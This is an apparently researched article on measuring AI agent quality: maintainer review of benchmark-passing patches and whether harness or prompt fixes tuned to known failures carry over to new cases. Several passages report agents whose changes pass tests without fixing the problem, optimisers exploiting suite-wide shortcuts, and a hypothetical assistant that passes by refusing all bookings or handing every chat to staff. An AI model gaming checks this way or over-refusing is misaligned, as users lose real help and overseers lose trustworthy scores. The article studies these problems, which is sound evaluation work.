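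Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes written by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes addressed 95 bug reports and other issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them much as they would any contribution, without being told whether a person or an agent had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged.

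The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. METR divides the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the tests' pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

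METR's adjustment is equivalent to the correction formula for language-model judges with coverage set to 100%, which assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad change. If the maintainers caught only 90% of bad changes, the 34% in the example would become 41% instead of 50%. The agents' adjusted scores may therefore be a little too high.

The 68% also matters for teams that rely on one expert. These maintainers knew their projects well and still rejected almost a third of the changes the projects had accepted. They probably rejected some because standards had changed, or because they were reviewing old issues without the projects' usual automated checks. They also rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were about details.

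Some of the agents' changes passed the tests without fixing the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The person who reported the bug might be happy with ugly code that fixes it, but the maintainers have to read and modify that code for years. Rejections for poor style therefore show that the tests missed something the maintainers wanted, but not that the change failed to give the person who reported the bug what they wanted.

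The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found many tests that rejected working solutions, but OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble solving. With only 27 issues, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave a bleaker result on less evidence:

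| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR's researchers | Four maintainers |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Issues | 18 | 95 |
| Average size of the human-written change | More than 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Test-passing changes reviewed | 4 | 265 |
| Share that reviewers would accept | None | Roughly half, after adjustment |

In the earlier study, the agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes and considered none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each. The original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours, so the agent had done a useful part of the job.

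All four of those changes lacked adequate tests of their own. In the later study, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which may explain part of the difference between the results. Also, zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about half.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might remove many of the style faults. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) may also do better.

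The leasing manager could run a similar test. The team would give her 50 conversations that had passed every grader, mixed with a few that had failed, and ask whether she would have been content to send those replies herself. At 30 seconds each, she would finish in less than half an hour.

### Asking the people who made the requests

The manager's answers would still be one expert's opinion, so asking the renters would be a more direct test. The company would choose conversations at random, including short and abandoned ones, and ask each renter the next day what she had wanted and whether she had got it. It would ask again a month later, because a renter may not discover a wrong answer about parking until then. Meanwhile, the team would run its graders on the same conversations, and the manager would label them without seeing the renters' answers.

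If one in five passing conversations had left the renter without what she wanted, the company would need about 250 replies to measure that share to within five percentage points. At a 30% response rate, it would have to contact more than 800 renters whose conversations had passed, which is less than a month's traffic. It should also phone a random 50 of those who didn't answer, since people who ignore surveys may be the same people who leave without complaining.

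The team could tell what to repair by looking at who disagreed. If renters and the manager both disliked conversations that the graders had passed, the team should work on the graders. If the manager and the graders approved of conversations that disappointed renters, the manager's criteria might be missing something, and the renters' accounts would suggest what to add. Some renters would probably describe a need they had never typed. Stricter grading of the final answer wouldn't uncover that need, so the company should add tasks in which the assistant has to ask about it. In one such task, the assistant would have to ask the woman moving from another state what she hoped to see in the video.

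## Whether fixes tuned to known failures work on new cases

The property company adds a line about video tours to the assistant's prompt, and the woman moving from another state now gets a truthful answer in every trial. The following week, a man with a broken leg asks whether someone could show him the two-bedroom on FaceTime. He wants much the same thing but uses none of her words. The suite contains only her message, so it doesn't test whether the fix works for his.

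A fix is overfitted if it works on the known failure but not on new cases like it. This can happen because the fix refers specifically to the known case, the tests reward changes in only one direction, the team tried many versions and picked one that scored best by chance, or the agent relies on a pattern that runs through the whole suite. Held-out tasks, which nobody uses while improving the agent, catch only some of these problems.

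### Fixes that name the known case

GEPA is a program that reads an agent's traces and rewrites its prompt. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, gave it 12 hard command-line tasks and 200 trials. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for three of the tasks by name. The lesson for a task called `configure-git-webserver` gives the usual location of the file that the grader requests. This may well help with that task, but not with an unrelated one such as recovering a lost password.

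A developer at the property company could do the same thing by hand. The instruction "If a renter asks to see the two-bedroom by video, say that we don't offer this" would probably fix the woman's task but might not help the man. "All tours are in person" covers both cases. A reviewer can see the difference immediately, but both instructions get the same score on a suite that contains only the woman's message.

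Automated bug repair can produce fixes that fail on new cases. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two tools that change a faulty program until it passes the supplied tests, then checked the repaired programs with separate tests. The repaired programs were unlikely to pass a larger share of the separate tests than before. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Novice programmers' repairs were also overfitted to the supplied tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

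### Tests that push in one direction

If the company's suite contains only rescheduling failures and checks only for a second booking, an assistant that refuses to book any tours would pass.

An assistant that hands every conversation to staff would pass any suite made up only of conversations that should have been handed over. But if 300 of the 2,000 monthly conversations need staff, employees would also receive 1,700 that the assistant could have handled alone. Overcorrection is usually less obvious than this.

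Anthropic guarded against this in its web search tests by including questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

Holding back some of the failures for testing doesn't help here. If the team holds back ten more handover failures, the assistant that hands over everything passes those too.

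### Picking the luckiest version

The next problem can occur even if nobody writes a bad fix. Suppose the company generates 20 equally good versions of its prompt, each with a 70% chance of passing any given task, and tests each version once on 30 tasks.

```
chance that one version passes at least 25 of the 30      8%
chance that at least one of the 20 does                   1 − 0.923²⁰ = 80%
expected score of the best version                        25.4 / 30 = 85%
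expected score of that same version on 30 new tasks       21 / 30 = 70%
```

The team would announce a 15-point improvement over the typical version, but all of it would be due to chance. With three versions instead of 20, the best would still score about 77% on average. As with the judge prompts, the effect is usually smaller in practice because real versions tend to pass the same tasks.

Running the winner on new tasks removes the bias, though 30 tasks give only a rough score, from about 54% to 86%. The team also has to choose the winner before it looks at the new results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EMHO*, improved the harness of simulated robots over ten rounds and set aside half of the tasks, but they reported the best score from any round on that half. On one set of object-handling tasks, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 39.4%. Some of that gain may be real, but comparing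 one starting score with the best of ten later ones overstates it.

### Shortcuts that the whole suite shares

Even a careful test on held-out tasks can miss a shortcut if the new tasks look like the old ones. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. When one of these documents states a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", a table begins on the next line 95% of the time. A program that improves the harness might therefore tell the agent to look for units just above each table. This advice works on the held-out questions because they are about the same documents, but it fails when the layout changes.

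Zhu and colleagues test for such shortcuts by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks while keeping the questions and answers the same. They then compare how much each harness improves on the starting harness before and after the change.

The clearest result comes from artificial accounting tasks in which researchers had planted shortcuts. HarnessEvolve, a method that already checks its changes on held-out tasks, improved the score by 11.7 points on 208 tasks it hadn't used. When the researchers removed the shortcuts, the improvement was only 3.0 points, a drop too large to be chance. But removing them also lowered the unmodified harness's score from 82% to 15%, so these tasks depended on shortcuts far more than most real work would.

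The evidence from real programming tasks, taken from SWE-Bench Pro, is more limited. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 points to 3.8 when the researchers changed the formatting of the bug reports and the order of the fields in tool results. Over 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks, that is a drop from nine extra passes to four. Zhu and colleagues' own method, CHASE, went from 12 extra passes to 11. CHASE searches for changes in presentation that reduce a harness's gain, then rejects later versions of the harness that lose too much of their gain under those changes.

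The property company could create a shortcut without noticing. Suppose its test calendar always lists free slots before booked ones, and an edit to the prompt tells the assistant to offer the first slot on the list. Every held-out task uses the same calendar, so the edit passes. The live calendar lists slots by time, so the assistant starts offering tour times that other renters have already booked.

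Relying on the order would do no harm if the live calendar also listed free slots first and always would. A shortcut is a problem only when it depends on something that differs between the tests and live use, or that somebody may later change.

### Studies that found little or no improvement

Several studies have measured how well fixes carry over to new tasks. Most had a program improve an agent's harness on some tasks of a benchmark, then ran the agent on others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which a model reads reports on an agent's traces and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and control code. They ran it with three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, starting from a harness whose only tool was for running commands.

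AHE normally also searches outside the benchmark for harnesses that others have tuned to it. The researchers switched this off, so any improvement had to come from the traces. They used 45 tasks to improve the harness, ten to choose the best version, and the remaining 34 to measure the result. In a separate experiment, they followed the usual practice and used all 89 tasks both to improve the harness and to score it.

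| Tasks passed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 held-out tasks, original harness | 63.3% | 72.1% | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| 34 held-out tasks, improved harness | 64.5% | 72.1% | 53.0% | 63.2% |
| All 89 known tasks, original harness | 69.9% | 75.9% | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| All 89 known tasks, improved harness | 73.0% | 78.6% | 57.4% | 69.7% |
| All 89 known tasks, at least one pass in five attempts | 83.2% | 89.3% | 64.6% | 79.0% |

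On the held-out tasks, the average didn't move. The changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to less than half a task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method tends to overfit severely. Their figures suggest a milder reading, because the new harness raised the single-attempt score by only 2.1 points even on the known tasks, which left little improvement to lose on new ones. Most of the apparent gain, from 67.6% to 79.0%, comes from counting a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. The original harness solved 82.0% when it was also given five attempts and any pass counted.

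The held-out test also can't rule out a gain of a few points. With three models, two runs and 34 tasks, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way if every trial is independent. The true margin is probably narrower because both harnesses attempted the same tasks, but it could still be wide enough to hide a gain of that size.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi ran a smaller test, with more varied results. They used three methods to improve an agent on the same 12 tasks, then ran each improved version on those tasks plus ten new ones, with two trials per task. Their published scores combine old and new tasks, but readers can work out the results for the new ones alone. The original agent passed 10 of the 20 trials on new tasks. GEPA's version passed 7, although it had done better than the original on the known tasks. The version from Meta Harness,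 which edits the harness code, passed 14, and RELAI-VCL's passed 13.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and they highlight its results on new tasks. RELAI-VCL has a higher combined score than Meta Harness (72.7% to 68.2%), but that lead comes from the 12 known tasks. GEPA's three lost passes could also easily be due to chance, so the prompt with the named lessons is better evidence of overfitting than the score.

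Each method then got another 200 trials, this time with all 22 tasks. GEPA reached 72.7% and RELAI-VCL 77.3%, but Meta Harness fell to 59.1%. A method can therefore make one useful round of changes and then fail to improve further, although Meta Harness's drop was only four passes in 44 trials.

### Studies in which the fixes carried over

The best evidence that such fixes do work on new cases comes from a test with far more new tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified to improve a coding agent's harness, then tested it on the other 450. Their method, HarnessCompass, raised the pass rate on the unseen problems from 51.6% to 60.4%, which means the agent solved about 40 more. AHE reached 54.7% from the same starting harness.

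The two methods differ mainly in a rule about what an edit may contain. HarnessCompass rejects any edit that mentions a particular task, test or internal name from the code under repair, as well as program branches that check for words found only in certain tasks. Before keeping any advice, the model that makes the edits must judge whether the advice would help with a library it had never encountered. This rule alone brought the score on the unseen problems to 58.4%.

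HarnessCompass next adds a step that asks the agent where the harness got in its way. When this step was added, the score on the 50 known problems rose from 62% to 66%, while the score on the other 450 fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a team watching only the known problems would have kept the step and believed it was helping. A further step that merges the useful edits and drops the rest brought the score on the 450 unseen problems up to its final 60.4%.

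The harness also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played no part in its development, raising its score from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 problems. However, these problems come from the same 12 Python projects as the known ones, and Django alone accounts for 231 of the benchmark's 500 problems. An agent that learned how to run Django's tests would benefit on nearly half of the benchmark. When Zhu and colleagues built their own version of HarnessCompass for OfficeQA, it scored 64.0% on held-out questions, against 68.0% for the original harness. The margins of error are wide, but banning edits that mention particular tasks doesn't guarantee an improvement.

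*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking success. For each of three benchmarks (a simulated shop, a text game about household chores, and a set of database questions), a small editor model read ten of the agent's failures and wrote a single patch for the harness. The patches raised the agent's success rate by 8.9 percentage points on 1,270 other tasks. The rate rose in all three repetitions, each of which used a different set of failures.

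One patch from the same project shows why a fix for a known failure can work on new cases. The agent kept buying products before it had chosen a required colour or size, so the editor wrote code that blocks a purchase if an option is missing or the price is over budget. In one task, the patch stopped the agent from buying a hairpiece until it had selected the colour black-brown. The rule doesn't mention hairpieces, and it applies to almost anything in the shop.

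However, before Shao and colleagues gave the editor the ten failures, they had trained it on 877 examples of good patches and about 1,500 batches of failures, all from other tasks in the same three benchmarks. During training, they rewarded it according to how well the agent performed after each patch. Two much larger models without this training received the same ten failures, and their patches lowered the success rate by an average of 4.3 and 0.4 points. A company that gives ten failures to an off-the-shelf model should expect results closer to these.

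### Why the results differ

The table compares the methods on tasks they had used and tasks they hadn't.

| Method and benchmark | Known tasks | Change on known tasks | New tasks | Change on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45 | +2.1 points (when run on all 89) | 34 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12 | +8.3 | 10 | −15 |
| Meta Harness, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12 | +4.2 | 10 | +20 |
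| RELAI-VCL, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12 | +16.7 | 10 | +15 |
| AHE, SWE-bench Verified | 50 | +9.0 | 450 | +3.1 |
| HarnessCompass, SWE-bench Verified | 50 | +12.0 | 450 | +8.8 |
| Harness-R1, three benchmarks | 10 each | not reported separately | 1,270 | +8.9 |

The number of known tasks explains little about whether fixes work on new cases. AHE had 45 on Terminal-Bench and HarnessCompass had 50 on SWE-bench, while Harness-R1 succeeded with ten per benchmark.

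The similarity between old and new tasks probably matters more. Nearly every task in the simulated shop involves searching, choosing options and paying, so one missing check can cause hundreds of failures. Terminal-Bench tasks range from cryptography to protein design, so a lesson from one may not apply to the next. AHE's results fit this explanation, since its fixes carried over a little on SWE-bench and not at all on Terminal-Bench. However, the comparison is uncertain because Terminal-Bench had few held-out tasks.

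Limiting what an edit may contain also seems to help fixes work on new tasks. On SWE-bench, almost three-quarters of HarnessCompass's gain on the known tasks carried over to the new ones, compared with about a third of AHE's gain.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a better harness may do little to improve results on Terminal-Bench, because strong models already solve most of the tasks that can be solved with a simple command-line tool. In support, they report large gains on difficult games. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when the agent could revise its own harness. But the agent revised the harness separately for each game and was then scored on that same game, so these gains don't show that the changes would work on other games.

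Even when there is room for improvement, the model writing the fixes has to be good at writing them. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had each of four models rewrite its own harness, then tested the results on held-out tasks. The two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained about five points. GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than two, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score.

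### From benchmarks to a company's own suite

None of these experiments used a production suite, where fixes could transfer better or worse. The leasing assistant works with one calendar, one set of rules and a few tools, so its tasks resemble the simulated shop more than Terminal-Bench. A sensible general fix should therefore have a good chance of helping other renters. But Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi warn that related failures may also give an optimiser more shortcuts, because the same trick can work on all of them.

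The researchers also let programs run hundreds of trials against reliable graders. A developer who reads five traces, edits two lines and reruns the suite has far less opportunity to pick a lucky version or fit the prompt to the tests. But the company may repeat this for years with the same tasks, and each small choice adds to both risks.

Where the team makes a repair also affects whether it works on new cases. Once the property company changes its booking tool so that moving a tour always removes the old booking, the repair works however a renter phrases the request. An instruction in the prompt works only if the model recognises the situation. But a repair in code can also be too narrow, for example if a developer writes a branch that looks for the words "two weeks from Friday".

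Most of the successes that companies and tool makers have reported don't establish whether fixes tuned to known failures work on new cases. Nurture Boss apparently measured its gain on tests written for the problem it had fixed, and Pioneer Agent measured its gain on failures it had trained on. AutoSaddler's gains on benchmark tasks it hadn't used are better evidence. Together with the results for HarnessCompass and Harness-R1, they make it likely that fixes based on known failures often help with new cases of the same kind. However, the size of the improvement on known tasks is a poor predictor of how much the fixes will help on new ones.

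### Which precautions catch which problem

| Problem | Held-out failures | Reworded variants | Passing cases | Fresh traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix names the known case | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overcorrection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky version | Yes, if the team uses them once | Partly | No | Yes |
| Shortcut shared by the suite | No | Only if the format changes too | No | Yes, if it fails in live use |

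Holding back failures is easy when there are plenty. The property company found 12 rescheduling failures, so it could use eight to develop the fix and keep four to test it. But passing all four would be weak evidence, because a fix that still fails a quarter of new cases would do so 32% of the time. For rarer failure types, such as the two dead links, there are too few to hold any back.

The team should preferably hold back the most recent failures, because the fix will have to work on future conversations. It should also keep near-duplicates in the same set. If a renter complained twice about the same booking, using one conversation to develop the fix and the other to test it would make the test too easy. Once a developer reads a held-out trace to improve the fix, that task is a known one and the team needs a replacement.

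Reworded variants take less work to produce. A model can rephrase "two weeks from Friday" in a dozen ways, and a fix that works only for the original phrase will fail on most of them. Someone has to check that the right answer stays the same, since "next Friday" means different days to different people. Variants written by a model also tend to be tidier than real messages, so the team should include some with typing errors, missing details or a second question. The team can also change how the information is presented, for instance by reordering the calendar entries or renaming a field in the tool's results, to check whether the agent relies on shortcuts.

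The remedy for overcorrection is to include cases the agent already handles correctly. The company can pair each conversation that needed a handover with a similar one that didn't, such as one where a renter asked about a gym and was happy to hear that there isn't one. RELAI-VCL goes further and rejects any edit that fixes a new task but breaks one the agent used to pass. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi think this also discourages narrow shortcuts, but their data offer little support for that, because Meta Harness has no such rule and did just as well on the new tasks. A lesson about one web-server task would also pass the check, since it gives the agent no reason to behave differently on other tasks.

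If each task is run only once or twice, a rule that rejects a fix whenever a previously passing task fails will reject some good fixes because of random failures. The team should therefore rerun an apparent regression before discarding the fix.

Fresh traces are the most convincing test, because nobody can tune a prompt to conversations that haven't happened yet. When the property company's manager read new conversations after the handover edit, some still went wrong. By then, the agent might have passed every test in a suite of known handover failures. But to get fresh traces, the company has to release the fix to at least some renters and wait for new conversations.

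Xu applies a similar idea during the improvement process. Each of five rounds uses 60 tasks from five benchmarks that the model hasn't worked on before, so an edit gets no credit for passing the task it was made for. Xu also limits how many lines each round may add, because rules that applied only to individual tasks built up in the harness during earlier trials without a limit. The gains of about five points came from all these measures together, so they don't show how much the new tasks contribute alone. When Xu later moved to a new type of work, each round included some tasks the agent had already solved, to check whether it was losing earlier abilities.

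Retiring tasks helps mainly by making room for new ones. If the team has spent a year adjusting the prompt to the same 40 conversations, the pass rate on them is a poor measure of progress. The team can move those conversations to the regression suite and replace them with failures from the past month. Deleting a task outright makes sense when the building's rules have changed.

### Why a regression suite can contain only known cases

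A regression suite checks whether the agent still does what it did before, and known cases suit that purpose. SQLite's developers can detect the return of an old bug with their own tests, without waiting for a user to report it. The pass rate is misleading only when someone presents it as an estimate of how well the agent serves new users. If the property company's agent passes all 40 cases in its regression suite, the company has learned that recent changes probably haven't broken the behavior those cases test.

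Overfitted fixes can still undermine this kind of suite. If the prompt quotes the woman's message and gives the correct reply, her task will keep passing even if a later edit makes the assistant offer video tours to everyone else. The team can prevent this by banning fixes that quote a test and by giving each important task two or three variants, so that a failure on any of them can reveal the loss of the general behaviour.

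### A comparison on live traffic

To test how well production fixes work on new cases, researchers could recruit a dozen companies and collect three months of failures from each. Within every common failure type, they would release a random half for fixing and withhold the rest. Teams at six of the companies would write fixes as usual, while a program such as HarnessCompass would write them at the other six. This would show whether the results for automatic methods also apply to fixes written by people.

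Each company would then run the old and new versions side by side on live traffic for a month. An expert who didn't know which version had produced each conversation would label a random sample from both. Detecting a fall in handover failures from 8% to 4% would take about 600 conversations from each version, or ten hours of reading in total at 30 seconds per conversation. The expert would also label all other types of failure, so overcorrection would show up in the same sample.

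The researchers could then compare how much each fix improved results on the failures the team had worked with, on the secret ones, and in live use. If all three improvements were similar, a team could trust its own suite and skip most of the precautions. If the secret failures predicted the live result and the known ones didn't, holding back a third of each failure type would be well worth the effort. If neither predicted it, the leasing manager would learn more from reading the next month's conversations than from any test score based on earlier ones.
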